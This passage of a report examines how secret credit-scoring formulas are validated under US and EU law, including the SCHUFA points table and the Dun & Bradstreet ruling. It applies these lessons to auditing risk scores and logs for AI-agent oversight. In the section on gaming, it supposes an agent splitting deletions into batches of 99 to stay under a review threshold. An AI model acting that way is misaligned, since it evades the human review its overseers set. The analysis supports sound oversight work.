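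In a separate amendment, the CFPB changed which lenders must collect data about small-business loan applications and which data they must collect. The compliance date is January 1, 2028, so outsiders will have to wait until after that to compare lenders' decisions on small businesses.

### Validation without publication

Regulation B also defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system, and the definition is close to what an auditor of AI risk scores would want. A system can qualify if it meets four conditions.

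| Condition | What the lender needs to have | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The system comes from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period | Dated records of applicants and how they repaid | What to do about refused applicants, who have no repayment record |
| Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as limiting bad debts | A definition of a bad loan | Whether that means one missed payment or a total loss |
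| The developer built and validated it using accepted statistical methods | Test results | How accurate is accurate enough |
| The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it to keep its predictive ability | Later outcomes for people with known scores | How often |

The commentary suggests calculating the delinquency rate for each range of scores, which gives the observed rates for a reliability table but not the predicted ones. A lender can do this without knowing the formula, so the many lenders that buy their scores can do it too.

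Under the definition, a lender may buy and use a scoring system that somebody else developed, even if the lender has no lending history of its own to test it on. Once the lender has enough experience, it must validate the system on that experience. If the system fails, it no longer qualifies for that lender, however well it works elsewhere. Hospitals learned from the Epic Sepsis Model that a system that works elsewhere can fail on their own patients.

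The definition doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The lender keeps them and shows them to an examiner on request, so someone outside the company can see whether the score works while its formula stays secret.

However, the definition only governs the use of age and doesn't create a general duty to validate credit scores. A lender whose system qualifies may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor, as long as it doesn't count against people aged 62 or over. Otherwise, the lender can still use the score, but without age in it. This gives lenders a fairly weak incentive to test their scores, but they have a stronger one, since a bad score loses them money. The provider of an AI risk score may not have that stronger incentive, because the harm from a mis-scored action may fall on someone else.

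### Rival scores on the same mortgages

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) has gone further and made credit scores with secret formulas compete. It oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of US mortgages from lenders. For years both relied on one old version of the FICO score, now known as Classic FICO. A 2018 law required a process for validating and approving scores, and FHFA wrote the rule for it in 2019.

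Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac assessed the models. They already had records of millions of past loans, including who had repaid. They needed the developers to provide scores for past borrowers and evidence of how the models performed, but did not need to reproduce the models.

The rule requires accuracy, reliability and integrity. A score is accurate if it ranks borrowers correctly by their risk of not repaying, and reliable if it stays accurate through the economic cycle. It has integrity if it uses relevant data that reasonably cover the borrower's credit history. The accuracy test doesn't cover calibration, which is whether predicted default rates match actual ones. That seems fair, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can work out the default rate at each score from their own loans. A company with few recorded outcomes can't do that, so it needs the provider's probabilities to be right from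 the start.

In October 2022 FHFA approved two models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. The three big credit reporting agencies jointly own the company behind VantageScore. The announcement did not include a table showing how often borrowers at each score had defaulted, so lenders and investors mostly had to trust the result. In July 2024 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released VantageScore 4.0 scores for past loans. Since they also publish repayment records for individual loans, outsiders could now test that score without knowing its formula. A year later FHFA said that lenders could start using VantageScore 4.0.

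Even this comparison has a selection problem. The past loans went to people who had already qualified under Classic FICO, generally with a score of at least 620, so the data mostly leaves out applicants who scored poorly on Classic FICO but might have scored better on VantageScore. The selection can also make the old score look worse than it is. Lenders rejected most of the low scorers, so the remaining scores vary less, and people approved with a poor score often had something else in their favour, such as a large deposit. This affects a new score less because lenders didn't use it to select the borrowers.

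The method would work quite well for AI agents. A company could give several providers the same list of past actions, with the outcomes removed, and ask each to score them with a fixed version of its model. The earlier proposal to compare providers' scores could only show which provider was more lenient. Here the company could also compare the scores with the actual outcomes to see which provider's were more accurate.

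### Bank guidance that expects secrecy

Banks use thousands of models besides credit scores, and many come from vendors. From 2011, the main US guidance on checking these models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

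SR 26-2 acknowledges that trade secrecy may keep a bank from seeing a vendor's code, data or methodology, but says its principles still apply. The bank should still understand the product's design, the data behind it and how well it performs, and should have it validated by its own staff or by outsiders. It should then keep monitoring the model and compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

Before monitoring begins, validation under the guidance has two main parts. The first examines whether the model's assumptions, data and design choices make sense. Secrecy makes this harder, though the guidance offers partial substitutes, such as benchmarking against other models. The second, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with results, and a bank can do it with only scores and outcomes. The Federal Reserve also wants "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find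 a fault, are independent enough to report it and have enough standing to get it fixed. A junior analyst who finds that a vendor's score is miscalibrated meets at most the first of these conditions.

The older letter said vendors should provide test results, state their products' limitations, and share the results of their own monitoring with clients. The new one describes what banks do and leaves that list out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the new expectations for vendor models "streamlined". A bank negotiating with a large vendor can therefore no longer cite a supervisor's letter saying that the vendor should hand over its test results.

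SR 26-2 also states that it can't be enforced. A bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, withdrew several older documents, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

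Then there is a footnote that excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. For the risk scores in graded oversight, the exclusion produces odd results. Suppose a large bank buys a score to supervise its AI agents:

- If the score comes from a conventional statistical model trained on past actions, the guidance applies to it.
- If a language model rates each action, as in AURA, the score is outside the guidance.
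- A fixed list of rules, such as "any deletion is high risk", is generally outside too, because the guidance doesn't count simple deterministic rules as a model.

All three could send the same payment through without approval. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including the kinds they had left out.

### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

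On November 4, 2026, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of what it calls SI. A footnote defines SI as the technologies that US law has until now called artificial intelligence, along with their future potential. The new term follows an executive order that changed the terminology. The footnotes also say the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest.

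The OCC's framework is final and in use, but it isn't binding. It creates no new requirements, and banks needn't assess themselves against it. The OCC intends to update it regularly, partly in response to feedback, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Almost all of its provisions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. It is still a good guide to what examiners might ask, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

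Its central idea is graded oversight, with stronger controls where an agent's failure or misuse would have worse consequences. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank may consider factors such as whether a decision can be reversed, how much it affects customers, how sensitive the data are, how freely the agent acts, and how wide its permissions are. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. This is a clear improvement on April's approach, under which the same simple agent would probably not have counted as a model.

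The OCC says a bank may base the risk tier on the degree of human oversight as well as on consequences. This is a concern because in graded oversight the tier is supposed to determine the oversight. A bank could add a human approval step, use it to justify putting the agent in a lower tier, and then apply lighter controls everywhere else. The lower tier is undeserved if the person approves nearly every request and misses most of the dangerous ones. An examiner would do better to ask for the tier before and after accounting for oversight, and for evidence that reviewers catch dangerous requests.

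The framework distinguishes two forms of human control. With a human in the loop, somebody reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it or the agent acts on it. With a human on the loop, somebody watches and can step in. Morrison Foerster reports that this person should have the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. Most such arrangements would struggle to provide that practical ability. In the running example, 90,000 low-tier actions a month is about one every 30 seconds, day and night. The framework lists operating volume among the factors that should influence the choice between the two forms, and it suggests that monitoring cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

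For products that a bank buys, the framework includes vendor risk in "assurance", meaning evidence that the controls keep working, along with documentation and auditability, testing, and internal audit. Under the framework, validation may have to adapt when a bank depends on a third party or on a model that changes continuously. A bank's inventory may also record where each system came from and who is responsible for it, and the bank may reassess a use when it changes materially. These records are sensible, but none of them exposes a formula. A bank can only reassess a changed score if the vendor tells it about the change, so the contract has to require that.

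Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state bank regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers for AI examinations.

Federal examiners can also look beyond the bank itself. The Bank Service Company Act lets them examine companies that perform certain services for banks, much as if the bank had done the work itself. Where that power covers a provider of risk scores, an examiner could ask to see a model that the bank's own auditors have never been shown. Nobody outside banking has an equivalent power, so a software company or hospital that buys the same score can see only what its contract allows.

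## What have European courts made credit scorers disclose, and what followed?

European borrowers have a broader right to an explanation than American ones, who learn their score and a few factors that lowered it. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that makes a significant decision about somebody entirely by computer must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation doesn't say whether that includes a secret formula. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract.

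### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, which had rated her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this wasn't enough. The decision became final, but the City of Vienna refused CK's request to enforce it. The city said Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although the company had told CK nothing new since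 the decision.

The explanation also seemed to be wrong. The information CK received described her credit standing as very good, but the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Administrative Court in Vienna, which heard her case against the city, saw clear signs that the information was false. It worried that the right to an explanation would be worthless if companies could give incorrect ones and the people affected could not check them.

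### Why CK's own score wasn't enough

The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert listed the personal data behind each factor (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. If everybody aged 30 to 39 gets the same value, for instance, CK has to know where the interval ends to check whether the company put her in the right one.

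With those four items she could recalculate her score. But a company could also invent a formula that happens to produce the right number. Suppose there are three factors, and the company says it weighted them equally when it really gave the first one half of the total weight:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 50%, 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
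| CK | 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Another customer | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 60 |

Both formulas give CK a score of 60, so she needs the other customer's record to tell which one the company used. This is why the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. To use the list fully, CK would also need the other people's factor values, which are their personal data. The Viennese court therefore asked whether the company could disguise the identities or show the data only to a judge.

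An auditor of AI agents who has trustworthy logs of the inputs and scores for thousands of actions is much better placed than CK was.

### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which data it used. The company has this duty even if its model is complicated.

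Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't fulfil the duty either, because most people couldn't understand it. CK therefore didn't win a right to the formula. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. CK couldn't test such an explanation herself, but an auditor who can submit altered data to the scoring model easily could.

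The Court considered two possibilities for the mismatch. If Dun & Bradstreet had never given CK the profile it prepared for the phone operator, she could demand it under her right to see her personal data. If the result used for the decision differed from the one she had received, the company had to explain how it arrived at the result that was used.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list, and it did not hold that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Staff at data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy, so giving them the information is a form of confidential review. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever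 it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found that incompatible with the GDPR, because a country can't fix the result of the weighing in advance.

I think this was a sensible compromise, but the Court's judgment came more than five years after an Austrian court first found the explanation inadequate. It concerns only how Dun & Bradstreet reached its result, so the company did not have to show that people with CK's score tend not to pay their phone bills. The right belongs to people affected by a decision about them. Most of an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a file, aren't decisions about a person, so an auditor of AI agents would usually need a contract or another law to get the same information.

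### Who owes the explanation

An earlier ruling had made it much harder for a credit agency to argue that only the lender decides. In C-634/21, from December 2023, the Court considered SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. As the law firm Heuking (2026) summarises the ruling, an agency that automatically produces a probability can itself be making an automated decision if that number is decisive for someone else's action, such as granting a loan. This puts the duty to explain the score on the agency, which knows the formula, while a lender that buys the score may be unable to explain it.

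Before Germany changed its law, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) pointed out that the word "decisive" had no general definition. A bank that also looks at an applicant's income could therefore argue that the score wasn't decisive.

### SCHUFA's points table

SCHUFA has data on about 68 million people, nearly all of Germany's adults. It introduced a new score on March 17, 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, and calls it "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". The trade association BIIA reports that the new score uses 12 of 250 possible criteria. For its older industry scores, SCHUFA describes only broad types of data, such as past payment defaults and credit use.

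The court rulings may have encouraged this, but they probably weren't the only cause. SCHUFA cites changes in consumer behaviour since 2016 and people's wish for control over their data. BIIA reports that SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, began making its procedures more transparent shortly after taking office about five years earlier, before either judgment.

Each criterion earns points, and the total lies between 100 and 999. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, lists the ranges, and SCHUFA's own pages give most of the exact steps. Here is the calculation for a tenant who moved for a new job eight months ago and opened a second bank account around the same time:

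| Criterion | Possible points | The tenant's situation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 4 years | 23 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | No credit card | 24 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 8 months | 6 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | None | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | One | 82 |
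| Inquiries outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0–66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | No loan | 61 |
| Credit status | 0–19 | No instalment loan | 9 |
| Mortgage or mortgage guarantee | 0–55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | Done | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | | **680** |

The tenant can also work out what would have changed the score, which CK could not have done from being told about "equal weighting". Ten years at the same address would be worth 63 points instead of 6, for a total of 737. Getting a first credit card now would immediately lower the score by 62 points. The tenant would lose the 24 points for having no card and get none for a new one, and a second inquiry would reduce the points for that criterion from 82 to 44. After a year the card would earn 23 points, still one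 fewer than having no card.

The table also lets outsiders check what SCHUFA says about the new score's weights. SCHUFA states that inquiries make up about 20% of the new score, compared with 40% of its current score for banks. The two inquiry criteria are worth up to 216 of the new score's 999 points, or 22%, which is consistent with the first figure, but outsiders cannot do the same calculation for the bank score.

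The tenant still can't see the lender's pass mark or which score the lender used. Each lender decides for itself whether 680 is enough, and many banks also consider income. Jäger reported in April that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business customers would use the new score at first, rising to half by the end of the year, and that the changeover for banks could take until 2028. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia criticised this because, in the meantime, people can't tell which score a company uses or how it is calculated. A tenant could check the published score exactly and still be refused a loan because of an older, secret one.

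### What the sum proves and what it leaves open

If the tenant's data are correct and SCHUFA reports 680, SCHUFA has applied its published rule. An edited score, an undisclosed formula or a false explanation would each produce a wrong total. Anyone with access to their own data can check this without an expert or a court.

The table has no default rates, though. If SCHUFA doubled the points for time at an address, people could still add up their scores correctly, but the scores might be worse at ranking people by risk.

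Lenders often scale a points system so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. If SCHUFA's score works like this, the probability of default $p$ at score $S$ follows

$$\ln\frac{1-p}{p} = a + bS$$

where $a$ sets the general level of risk and $b$ sets how much one point matters. The published table contains neither. Suppose 2% of people with 737 points default. If the odds double every 50 points, the expected default rate at 680 is 4.3%. If they double every 100 points, it is 2.9%. The tenant's move would more than double the risk in one case and raise it by less than half in the other, with the same 57 points missing from the total.

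SCHUFA says it replaced percentages with points for clarity. Points are easier to add up, but a total of 680, like AURA's score of 58, can't be tested for calibration until someone measures the default rate for that score.

The descriptions of individual criteria have the same gap. SCHUFA says it gives points for staying at one address because statistics show a higher risk of payment difficulties among people who have moved recently. The description omits how much higher the risk is and whether it remains after accounting for the other eleven criteria.

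Lenders that use the score can check how well it predicts repayment, since they know which of their customers paid. Consumer groups can't, because they know the formula but have no repayment records. Even lenders have no repayment records for the people they refused. People with an unpaid default are missing too, because SCHUFA gives them no score and only tells the lender that a default exists. A low default rate among people with scores would therefore leave out many of those most likely to cause losses.

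### Complaints about the new score

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) analyses complaints about the new score that German consumer advice centres collected between March and May 2026. People reported that their rating had fallen from "excellent" to "acceptable" although their finances and payment habits hadn't changed. One man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts had 695 points. A 22-year-old objected that SCHUFA treated ordinary features of being young as risks.

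Others couldn't get answers. One man wrote to SCHUFA in early April asking for information and a correction, and had heard nothing by early May. Another wanted to correct the record of how long he had lived at his address, but SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence. He also couldn't find out where the wrong date had come from.

vzbv states that these are descriptions of particularly striking cases and can't show how common such problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. They also can't show that the score is inaccurate. Wealth isn't one of the twelve criteria, so the man with the savings may well be a safer customer than his score suggests, but the score could still be right on average for everybody with 695 points. A fall on the day of the changeover isn't proof of an error either, because the two scores use different criteria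 and scales.

The complaints show a limit of publishing only the new formula. Someone whose rating dropped overnight needs both formulas to find out why the new system gives a worse result than the old one, and the old formula is still secret. People can also know exactly how many points an address is worth without knowing why SCHUFA has recorded the address as ten years newer than it is. Explaining such errors requires a record of where each entry came from.

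SCHUFA has responded to some of the criticism. It had told people that the old and new scores weren't directly comparable. Jäger reports that, when asked about young people, SCHUFA replied that two-thirds of those aged 18 to 25 have a rating of "good" or "excellent" and that their scores can improve quickly. vzbv notes that SCHUFA says it is working on how it treats people who switch contracts. But one man who asked for a review of his score says he was told only that it was correct and couldn't be changed.

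The figure for young people helps answer the claim that they can't get a good score, but it doesn't answer the 22-year-old's objection. SCHUFA says age isn't a criterion. Yet, all else being equal, a 22-year-old who got a first overdraft and a first credit card at 18 will have at least 68 points fewer than someone who has held both for 20 years. Anyone can calculate this from the published table, which is an advantage of openness. Whether the difference is justified depends on how often the two groups fail to pay.

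### Section 37a

Germany has since rewritten its law on scoring. Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, published in the federal law gazette in May (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), permits scores that predict a person's behaviour for a contract, or their ability and willingness to pay, only under certain conditions. The section took effect on November 20, 2026, and the research institute iff (2026) notes that companies had until then to adapt.

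A company may not produce the score using a person's age, sex, name, address data, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or especially sensitive data such as health data. Nobody may score a minor. A scientifically recognised statistical method must show that the remaining data are relevant to the predicted behaviour.

On request, the company must tell the person four things:

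- which of their data and which criteria it used
- how it weighted the categories and individual criteria that influenced the score most
- how meaningful the particular score is
- which scores it produced and who received them

The last item would have helped CK directly, since she could have compared the score in her letter with the one the phone operator got. The third could turn out to be the most important for calibration. It uses the German word *Aussagekraft*, which roughly means informative value. A company might satisfy this requirement by saying that 680 is a good score, but a demanding court might expect the default rate among people with 680 points, which a points table leaves out. The text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

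It also doesn't require a company to publish evidence that its data are relevant. Even relevant data don't guarantee a calibrated score. Recent moves could predict missed payments, for example, but the score could give them three times the weight they deserve. Somebody outside the company has to examine the evidence, and that may not be the financial supervisor. BaFin, the German supervisor, explained in *Role of supervisors in the use of credit scores* (2019) that it didn't supervise credit agencies or monitor their calculation systems. That leaves much of the work to the data protection authorities and the courts. The new law adds section 37a to the rules that consumer associations can enforce through injunctions, so a person in CK's position may not have to act alone.

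Companies must keep the information needed for these answers for one year, less than half as long as in the US. That is a short period for testing scores against outcomes, since many defaults happen later.

The ban on address data could affect the new SCHUFA score. Up to 94 of its points depend on how long someone has lived at an address, and the law leaves unclear whether address data include length of residence. While the bill was under discussion, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that the ban would endanger established methods of preventing fraud and harm consumers. The fraud objection is serious, but it is weaker as a defence of awarding points for length of residence.

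### Copying, gaming and lost accuracy

SCHUFA's decision to publish makes it possible to look at the usual arguments for secrecy in a real case.

A rival that copied SCHUFA's table would still lack its data on 68 million people and the roughly 11,000 companies that can draw on that data. Fear of copying is therefore a weaker reason for SCHUFA to keep its formula secret than for a company that sells risk scores for AI agents. That company's customers already hold the inputs, such as the command and its destination, so with a published formula they could calculate the scores themselves and stop paying.

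Gaming is a more serious worry, but SCHUFA itself gives advice on getting a better score. It recommends taking one large loan instead of several small ones, keeping contracts for a long time, and comparing accounts within a short period, because it counts inquiries within 28 days only once. Paying bills on time raises the score and also makes a person a better risk. Keeping an unwanted credit card for 15 years probably doesn't make them a better risk, but few people would go to that trouble, and no one can do it at short notice.

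Disclosure also has a downside. vzbv describes people who feel forced to stay with a bank or provider to protect their score. If the formula had been secret, they might have switched and lost the same points without knowing it, so I think the criterion that penalizes switching is more to blame than its publication.

The harder problem with scoring models is that builders usually fit the weights to data on people who didn't know them. Someone who puts off opening a second account to protect their score may be less reliable than someone who never wanted one. If enough people do this, the default rate at a given score can rise even though the scoring table hasn't changed. A provider that publishes its formula should therefore retest it on cases from after publication.

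AI agents could game a formula much faster than borrowers can. Suppose a published rule sends any deletion of more than 100 files to a person for approval. An agent that gets better results when nobody interrupts it could learn to delete 99 files at a time, thousands of times over, before anyone tests the rule again. That is a good reason to withhold exact thresholds for agents from the public, but not from auditors.

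The incentives also differ. Borrowers have good reason to recalculate a score that makes them look risky, but a company running AI agents benefits from scores that are too low. If the formula were published, the company could check its scores but would have little motive to do so.

The third argument is that openness makes a score less accurate. SCHUFA says it achieved transparency by simplifying its scores and using fewer criteria, but doesn't say in that explanation whether the new score predicts default as well as the old ones. Dropping more than 200 possible criteria could have reduced accuracy a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much they added to the twelve that remain.

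If making formulas simple enough for everyone to add up greatly reduced their accuracy, that would be a reason to keep them complex, but not to hide them from auditors, who can run a model with 250 inputs on a computer. SCHUFA could measure the loss of accuracy by testing its old and new models on the same past borrowers, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did when they tested rival scores on past loans. It could publish the two AUCs and a table of default rates by score without revealing anything more about the old formula.

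## What can standard logs and model documents show an auditor?

A provider that won't share its formula can still give an auditor a log and a model document. The log records every oversight decision, including the action the agent proposed, its risk score and who approved it. The document describes the scoring system in general terms, including its purpose and test results. An auditor can compare log entries with what happened. The document's claims are harder to check, and checking them usually requires a log.

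### One log entry

In the running example, suppose an agent wants to delete 240 files from a shared folder. The score is 14%, so the action waits for a person, who approves it. Six days later a colleague notices that 30 of the files were still needed. A useful log would contain this entry:

| Field | Entry | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete 240 files in the folder "Invoices 2025" | Whether the declared model gives the action the same score again |
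| Time | March 3, 14:07:12 | Whether the score came before the decision |
| Agent's model | Version 2.1 | Whether harm became more common after the agent changed |
| Scorer version | 4.2 | Which entries belong in the same calibration test |
| Score | 14% | Calibration, together with the outcome |
| Threshold | 10% | Whether the provider moved it |
| Tier | High | Whether the tier follows from the score and the threshold |
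| Reviewer's decision | Approved at 14:09:40 | How often reviewers refuse, and how long they take |
| Override | None | How often staff changed a score or tier by hand |
| Outcome | Harmful, reported March 9 | Calibration, together with the score |

An auditor can do some of these checks with only a spreadsheet. Every entry with a score of 10% or more should be in the high tier and have a reviewer's decision. Entries that break this rule would reveal an unannounced change of threshold.

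The outcome is the field most likely to stay empty, because somebody has to fill it in later. It is best added as a second entry that refers to the first, so that nobody has a reason to reopen old records. An empty outcome can mean that a reviewer looked and found no harm, that nobody looked, or that the action never ran, and the log has to distinguish these cases. If reviewers check 3,000 low-tier actions and the outcome is blank for the other 87,000, an auditor who reads a blank as "no harm" will think the score is far better than it is.

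None of the ten fields contains the formula. The action and the score reveal the most about it, because someone with thousands of these pairs could train a model to imitate the scoring model. A customer that buys its scores already has those pairs, so showing them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement adds little risk, though publishing them would add more. The threshold reveals nothing about how the scoring model works.

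### The candidates for a common format

Several groups have proposed a common audit format, which would give every company's logs the same fields. An auditor who visits five companies would then not have to learn five different formats.

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems. ISO and IEC circulated a draft of it for a vote as *Artificial intelligence* (2025). According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, while its European companion, EN 18229-1, was still at the enquiry stage. BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dated May 28, is the British edition of that companion draft. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, already lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 and its European version as a final draft.

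*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log specifically for AI agents. Sharif, who works for the company CyberSecAI, submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and its page for the March version describes the proposal as an individual draft and shows no sign of consensus behind it. Among the competing proposals, *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) includes a package of records for regulators to inspect, and another IETF draft would link each action to the user's intent and to the chain of agents that passed the task along.

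OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets standard names for the data software emits while it runs. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields for generative AI. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on a software vendor's blog, that the project moved these fields to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21.

A bill of materials for ordinary software lists the components, so that a buyer can see whether a product contains a part with a known flaw. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) extends the idea to agents. Its format lists an agent's tools, how much the agent may do alone, which actions need approval and what the company logs. It describes the agent but has no entries for individual decisions.

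| Format | Status in 2026 | Risk score | Threshold | Harm found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in June | Fits in an entry's general content | Not among the 2025 draft's basic components of an entry | Not among them either |
| Agent Audit Trail | Individual draft | Optional field | No field | No field |
| OpenTelemetry | In development | Fields for an evaluation's score and label | No field | No field |
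| AgentRiskBOM | Research prototype | One score for the whole agent | Approval rules only | No field |

So a company could adopt any of these formats and still leave an auditor unable to test calibration. The existing fields can also mislead. In Sharif's format, the outcome "success" means that the action completed as intended, so deleting the 240 files would count as a success. The optional risk score is the agent's own assessment of its action, and the format has no field for the version of a separate scorer. Companies may add fields to an entry, and other software should preserve them. They could already record the missing threshold and scorer version this way, but two companies would probably name the fields differently.

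Sharif's log format requires denials and referrals to a human to be recorded before the action would run. This solves a problem with ordinary logs, where entries can be written after the action, so a line reading "denied" doesn't prove that anything stopped it. To protect privacy, the format also bans raw inputs from the log and stores digital fingerprints of them instead. An auditor therefore can't recalculate a score from the log alone. The company has to supply the original input from another system, and the auditor can use the fingerprint to check whether it is the same one.

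The ISO/IEC draft requires organizations to consider risk when they decide which events to log, and to explain and justify their criteria. Logging selectively is reasonable given storage costs and privacy, but in graded oversight the auditor needs a complete list of low-tier actions to draw a random sample. If a company used its risk score to decide what to log, it would have the fewest records of the actions that the score had wrongly rated as safe.

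### Why the same fields don't give the same score

Even if every log had a "risk score" field, a score of 30 from one provider might not mean the same as a 30 from another. According to OpenTelemetry's notes, a value of 1 could mean "relevant" under one evaluator and "not relevant" under another.

Two risk formulas can give the same agent different labels, as Dutta and Moharir's work on AgentRiskBOM shows. They described 13 open-source agents in their format and scored each out of 100 using six inputs, including its autonomy, its most dangerous tool and the sensitivity of its data. They then scored the same agents with a second formula that subtracts penalties and uses different weights. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, where 1 means both formulas rank the agents in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. But when the scores were converted into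 five labels, such as "Moderate", "Elevated" and "High", the formulas gave the same label to only 6 of the 13 agents (46%).

Two risk formulas can rank agents in the same order and still give them different labels. If one formula scored every agent ten points higher than the other, the order would be the same, but every agent within ten points of the next boundary would move up a label. The label matters more than the ranking in graded oversight because it determines whether a person looks at the action.

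With only thirteen agents, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.3 to 0.9. The conditions also strongly favoured agreement, because the same people wrote both formulas and applied them to the same facts. Providers with secret formulas and different inputs would probably agree less. Dutta and Moharir recommend the score for deciding what to examine first, and want security reviewers to help set the boundaries between labels.

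Their format is better at showing changes. They made 33 changes to the agents' records, such as removing an approval step or switching off logging, and their software identified all of them. This is a fair test of the software, but it assumes that a company updates its record when it changes its agent.

### Converting scores to harm rates

Providers can keep their own scales if somebody measures how often the actions in each band cause harm. These are the observed rates of a reliability table, worked out for each provider under one definition of harm. Suppose provider A scores from 0 to 100, provider B scores from 1 to 10, and the reviews give these results:

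| Provider and band | Reviewed | Harmful | Harm rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "low" (0–30) | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.02–0.3% |
| A, "medium" (31–60) | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.2–1.2% |
| B, "low" (1–4) | 3,000 | 15 | 0.5% | 0.3–0.8% |
| B, "medium" (5–7) | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 2.0–4.3% |

Provider B's "low" rating is about as risky as provider A's "medium". If a company lets 90,000 "low" actions run each month, it can expect about 90 harmful ones (0.1%) with A and 450 (0.5%) with B, although both logs would label the actions "low". If it accepts harm from at most 0.3% of actions, it can let A's "low" actions run unattended but needs a stricter threshold for B. Neither provider has to reveal its formula for the company to set these thresholds.

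The comparison is fair only if the agents do similar work or both providers score the same actions. For example, B's customers may let their agents make payments, while A's customers only let theirs edit drafts. A company should also measure the rates on its own agents before relying on them, and again whenever the scorer version changes. For the highest band, where reviewers refuse many of the actions, the rate still has to depend partly on expert judgement.

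### What happens when the auditor gets a reduced log

Logs contain personal data and business secrets, so a company may offer an auditor totals, a small extract or an anonymised copy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how such limited access affects an audit by simulating audits and comparing their results with those from complete data.

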